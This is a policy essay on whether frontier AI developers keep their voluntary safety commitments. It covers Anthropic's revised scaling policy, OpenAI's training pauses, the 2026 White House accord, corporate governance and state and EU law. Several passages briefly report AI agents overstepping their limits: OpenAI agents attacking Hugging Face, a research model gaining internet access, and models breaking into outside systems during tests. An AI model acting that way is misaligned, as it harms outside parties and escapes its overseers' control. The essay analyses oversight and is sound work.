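At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group covered more of the frontier developers, since it included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

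Most of the leading American companies published something by the deadline. xAI published a draft that was largely placeholders, then a fuller version six months late. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, not including Zhipu. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, also found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher, it concluded that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside checks on compliance were still limited.

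Independent graders have been harsher. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the panel relied mostly on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so the index has some of the same limits as Wang and colleagues' study.

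The promise to publish was therefore widely kept, at little cost. Nobody had yet tested the promise to stop.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy did change the company's behaviour while compliance was feasible. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which required it to make certain models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes how several departments had to build classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partners that sold the models to run the same checks. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic, believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the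 policy. He is defending his own work, but few people are better placed to judge what would have happened without the policy.

Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led the company to concentrate on protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its network. He worries that broader but duller security work may have suffered.

The next levels would have required far more. They implied protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection as "currently not possible". The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky could see no way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

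On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the magazine, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

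Karnofsky's reasons go beyond competition. He thinks governments will probably see a company that stops alone on ambiguous evidence as crying wolf, and that rigid commitments can distort the judgement of people who have to keep them. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He also points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies.

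Others had understood the promise differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people relying on those promises. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient.

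Karnofsky may be right that the old commitment was a bad one, because a company that pauses for two years while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how anybody builds superintelligence. In that case, Anthropic should have promised something else in 2023, because other people made decisions based on its promise. Anthropic dropped the pause clause after about two and a half years, without ever having paused under it.

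Nobody outside the company could have prevented the revision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust that appoints some of the company's directors. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but Anthropic had written a separate, thinner document to comply with it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026.

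A conditional promise might have lasted longer. In an assurance game, "we will stop if these four companies stop" is easier to keep than "we will stop". Karnofsky doubts that the race is a coordination problem of this kind. If he is right, even a well-drafted conditional promise would achieve little, because the other companies would never meet the condition.

### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

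Google's pledge lasted longer and lost it some business. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that ruled out certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It let the Maven contract expire. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

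On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By then the military market had grown, rivals were already selling to it, and seven years had passed since the staff protests. Google had written the pledge itself and was free to delete it, and no customer, court or regulator had a right to object.

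Both companies cited competition when they abandoned their promises, as one would expect from the race models. Neither decision required a founder with transhumanist goals.

### OpenAI's pauses

By contrast, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards. Weeks earlier, one of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October.

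A halt of 11 days is about an eighth of the best open model's 93-day lag. That is a real sacrifice for a company with rented chips sitting idle, but it would not lose the company its position. OpenAI also accepted lasting restrictions. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before staff can use it, and another before release.

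The pauses meet the cost half of the test for binding, but it is less clear that a rule caused them. OpenAI imposed both on itself after its own systems had failed in ways that could have led to lawsuits, new laws or something worse. In the condition for compliance, the incidents raised the company's estimates of d, the added risk of catastrophe, and p, the chance of a penalty. Earlier warnings had achieved less. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded for months before the Hugging Face attack.

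OpenAI's leaders could have ended either pause early or never started it. A competitor with the same evidence would have been equally free to continue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to give outside evaluators access to some of their internal work. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and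 ask to delay publication.

Outside evaluation addresses the main weakness of the safety frameworks, which is that each company judges its own compliance. An evaluator who sees unreleased models can notice a breach that no outsider would otherwise hear about, and the company could lose customers and staff over a critical report. But evaluators can't stop a training run. They have access because the companies invited them, and a developer could decline to renew the agreement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

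No public rule required either company to do this. Both had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and both had signed a pact with the president that called for independent evaluators.

### The White House accord

That pact is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which six companies signed during OpenAI's second pause. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea and circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it among the guests at a White House lunch.

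The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
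- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The accord covers the five largest American developers and their most important chip supplier. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Amazon's absence from the accord became more important two months later, when it released its open model Ergo.

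The accord carries no penalty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police". The text allows that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

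The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on one (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

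The dates make the accord easier to check, since by New Year a company will either have hired an auditor or not, but they don't make it demanding. Stan notes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. The companies will also choose their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin without knowing what to check. Gallagher had earlier warned that auditing achieves little if the standards are hollow. In financial auditing, a separate board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and companies can't write the rules for their own audits.

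The accord may bind some companies but not others. Anthropic's policy had provided for some outside review since February, and OpenAI had four outside assessors before the deadlines existed, so hiring an auditor should change little for them. It may be a bigger change for Meta or SpaceXAI. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets out what the company must do if the auditor finds a serious problem and the board's committee ignores it.

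### What nuclear operators and chemical companies did

Other industries have long regulated themselves without legal penalties, sometimes successfully. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the industry's predicament, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the companies.

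INPO teams, which include staff from other operators, spend about two weeks at a plant. Their reports are confidential, which encourages frankness, but the chief executives learn at an annual meeting how each company's plants rate. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers got executives to act when written advice had not. They also had a financial incentive, because the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's assessments into account.

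This pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Safety at American plants improved greatly over the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed.

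After gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, America's main chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a programme whose codes of conduct all its members had to adopt. During the 1990s, the programme required no outside inspection and the association didn't expel members for falling short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the pollution of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some of the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties can attract companies that want its good reputation without meeting its standards.

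Later research complicates this verdict. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same economists found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion at one plant frightens people who live near others, whereas somewhat higher emissions at one company do little harm to other companies.

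| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the main trade association | Five developers and Nvidia |
| Inspection | Teams that include peers visit each plant | No outside inspection required | An auditor that each company hires |
| Comparison | Chief executives see one another's ratings | Companies report their own progress | None announced |
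| Penalty | Embarrassment, insurance costs, pressure on executives | None in practice | None |
| Regulator behind it | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution law but not the codes | None named |

INPO had three advantages: an accident at one member would hurt them all, members could compare themselves with their peers, and a regulator that could close a plant backed INPO up. The first applies only partly to frontier developers. A catastrophe at one lab could bring strict laws for all of them, and the incidents of 2026 already led to a pact that covers companies whose models had caused no trouble. But after a smaller failure, customers may just move to a rival. The nuclear operators of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their secrets with INPO's inspectors at little risk. An AI developer that opened its training methods to a team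 from its closest competitor could lose its lead within weeks.

Comparison would be easier to arrange. The six signatories already plan to meet regularly, and they could have one set of evaluators rate them all on the same tests and show the results to every chief executive. The industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that publishes technical reports on safety but doesn't inspect its members. Its six members were the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, though the Forum may have attracted companies that were already more careful.

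Ratings would put more pressure on the commercial developer, whose chief executive answers to investors and large customers, than on the mission-driven lab. A founder who considers the other companies reckless or timid has little reason to care about a poor rating from them. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a nuclear plant whatever its executives thought of their peers, but the White House accord gives no agency the power to halt a training run.

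## Owners, boards and employees

Someone inside the company might have that power. A regulator's fine has to outweigh the $100 billion that a breach was worth in the earlier example. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can instead give the decision to someone who values winning less or fears catastrophe more. This works only if the directors are willing to act and the company still functions afterwards.

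### What a public benefit corporation must do

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and look after the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, describes this benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

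The duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgement would approve.

Only shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against other interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on Anthropic's filing published by KSL, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 2% would cost $30 billion. Listing therefore allowed thousands of investors to sue who could not have done so before. But they may sue because the company gave up too much profit, and a member of the public who fears an unsafe model cannot sue under this duty.

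A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. xAI, which began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, had done so by May 2024, but this became widely known only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI began with a stricter structure. When the nonprofit created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, its board kept control and capped investors' returns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. However, OpenAI itself decides which rivals count as careful and how close they are.

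On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could overrule them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anybody who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

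This is weaker evidence about safety rules than it may seem. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The directors also told the staff very little, and fewer employees might have signed if the board had shown them, say, a dangerous test result that Altman had hidden. Still, the directors had all the legal power they needed, but they lost because they couldn't make the staff stay.

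### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the business would have become a typical public benefit corporation (PBC), alongside a separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. The Delaware attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. The public therefore had a representative who could go to court, which it wouldn't have with an ordinary PBC.

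OpenAI changed its plan, and in October 2025 both offices agreed not to object, on conditions. The Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the PBC.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
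- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the PBC's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the PBC's mission or give up its sole right to appoint directors.

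A San Francisco court settles disputes over California's memorandum, and neither side can end it alone. The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty because it excludes profit entirely. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the OpenAI Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, so it would survive if the Foundation sold its 26% financial stake.

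The weakness is that most of the people who hold these powers also direct the company they oversee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, Altman or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

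Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, and its failure supports Weissman's pessimism.

The attorneys general have been more active. Delaware's Kathy Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, her office subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which the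 state could use against any developer, whatever its corporate structure.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He had put $38 million into the nonprofit in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

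The verdict form described by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested Musk would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Unless the appeal succeeds, the case does not settle whether a donor can hold an AI developer to its mission. It does show that a promise can be hard to enforce when a company abandons it gradually, because a lawsuit may look premature until it is too late to file.

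### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust has a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Another special share gives the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining three directors. The founders could give away 98% of their stock and keep that majority, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' special share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

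On paper, the trust's directors could outvote the founders' directors by four to three and dismiss Dario Amodei. The trustees also don't sit on the board they appoint, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. But the founders helped to choose the first trustees, and the prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

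Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has turned the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 into a formal vote. He also sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions, but that Anthropic has not disclosed the rules for doing so.

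### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which increased the legal risk of making false public statements about safety. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they have to show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it. Safety claims can fall under these rules. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

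A listed developer that says it runs a certain test before every release therefore takes a legal risk if it secretly stops. But it can drop the test openly, because securities law punishes deception rather than danger. Vague language also lowers the legal risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. To challenge that statement, a plaintiff would have to prove what the company's leaders believed. Boeing's penalty is also only 0.2% of that illustrative $100 billion, although private lawsuits can cost more.

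Anthropic warns in its prospectus that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, so they can't demand growth by voting. They still have influence because the company needs money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for compute and infrastructure at $417 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. The difference has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and a long pause would deter all three.

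Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Investors who bought shares on those terms could fairly expect it to keep racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both may be right, because a company can make many moderate sacrifices and still be unable to make a very large one.

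Investors also seem unlikely to insist on more control. Lichtenberg cites figures on technology listings going back to 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal voting rights outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, and companies with equal voting rights did 2.4 points worse than similar stocks. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public duties.

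### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to the management of Alphabet, Google's parent. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but never published the members' names. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes, though neither is its chief executive.

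At Meta and SpaceX, the leader is also the controlling owner. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. Elon Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes before it absorbed xAI in February 2026. Other shareholders can sell or sue, but they can't vote the leader out. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee on safety at each company, but Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors who would serve on Meta's.

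| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who inside could overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders' votes decide three | The trust's directors, unless founders and employees overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding a majority of votes | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
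| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, as long as he keeps his votes |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | Nobody, as long as he keeps his votes |

### What employees can do

Employees can restrain even a leader whom shareholders can't remove, because frontier research depends on a small number of people who could easily find work elsewhere. The clearest success is the protest at Google over Project Maven. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Two months later, Google said it would not renew the contract, which was small at first but could have grown to $250 million a year, according to internal emails reported at the time.

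Employees did not keep that power. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

Resignations at OpenAI have exposed problems more often than they have fixed them. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. That month the press also revealed that departing employees risked losing their equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

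In June, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Whistleblowers later gained partial legal protection. The pressure won employees more freedom to speak, a much smaller concession for OpenAI than giving up a fifth of its compute would have been.

Employees can even make a race worse by leaving. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and started a competing frontier developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra competitor usually raises the risk. The departures also left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to object.

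Amodei describes a gentler form of pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". His account is plausible, because scarce researchers are worth a great deal and many safety practices cost little in comparison. OpenAI made agreements with embedded evaluators a few weeks after Anthropic did, which fits his account, although OpenAI also had other reasons to make them. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no example of a rival that delayed a major model because recruits asked it to.

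Employees may also want the company to go faster. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI employees sided with Sam Altman after the board dismissed him. Some admired Altman or believed in the mission, and many had shares whose value depended on keeping the company together. A year's pause would also cost researchers money at a developer that pays them largely in stock.

The leader of a commercial developer faces several internal checks, but none is reliable. Directors can dismiss the leader unless a founder controls the votes, a false claim about safety can lead to a lawsuit, and researchers can move to a competitor. Investors and employees would probably support a short delay that prevented a scandal but resist one that gave up the company's lead.

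The mission-driven lab has almost none of these checks. Its founder chooses the directors, and its investors knew the plan when they put in their money. Its few hundred specialists could stop the work if enough of them refused, but most joined because they wanted to build superintelligence. The founder could give some power away in advance, as Anthropic's founders did when they let a trust choose most of the board, but a founder who believes nobody else can be trusted with superintelligence is unlikely to do that.

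## Laws, courts and government pressure

A founder who won't voluntarily give up power still has to obey the law. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. American officials also press developers through lawsuits, contracts and requests of uncertain legal force. By December 2026, some of this pressure had probably cost developers more than the new laws.

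### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two classes of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

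Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Materially false statements about these matters are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

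SB 53 therefore gives legal force to a framework that the company writes itself. The company can weaken this framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its commitment to pause even if that commitment had been in its SB 53 framework. In Fortune (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

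Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

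Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which applies only to large developers and may not exceed $1 million per violation.

Lawmakers weakened the bill to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update some of the definitions. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

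No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with the GPT-5.3-Codex release described earlier. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It requires safety plans and transparency reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write detailed rules, so New York can tighten its requirements without returning to the legislature. The office can enforce some duties and the state's attorney general can enforce others,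 according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York also cut its maximum penalties before the law was final. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment lowered them by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. The final version applies to models developed or operated in New York, exempts academic research and omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes "modest".

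Illinois went further in July 2026 by passing a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California followed in September with two laws that set criteria for auditors and verification organisations. But Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state's registry of auditors isn't due until January 2029. The companies will probably have replaced their present models several times by then.

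### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

The Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model (including by attacking it), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then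 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is less than half the maximum for social scoring. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Such cases can be slow. Under another EU law, the Commission investigated Elon Musk's social network X for two years before fining it €120 million in December 2025.

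A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each covered model before release, and report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm.

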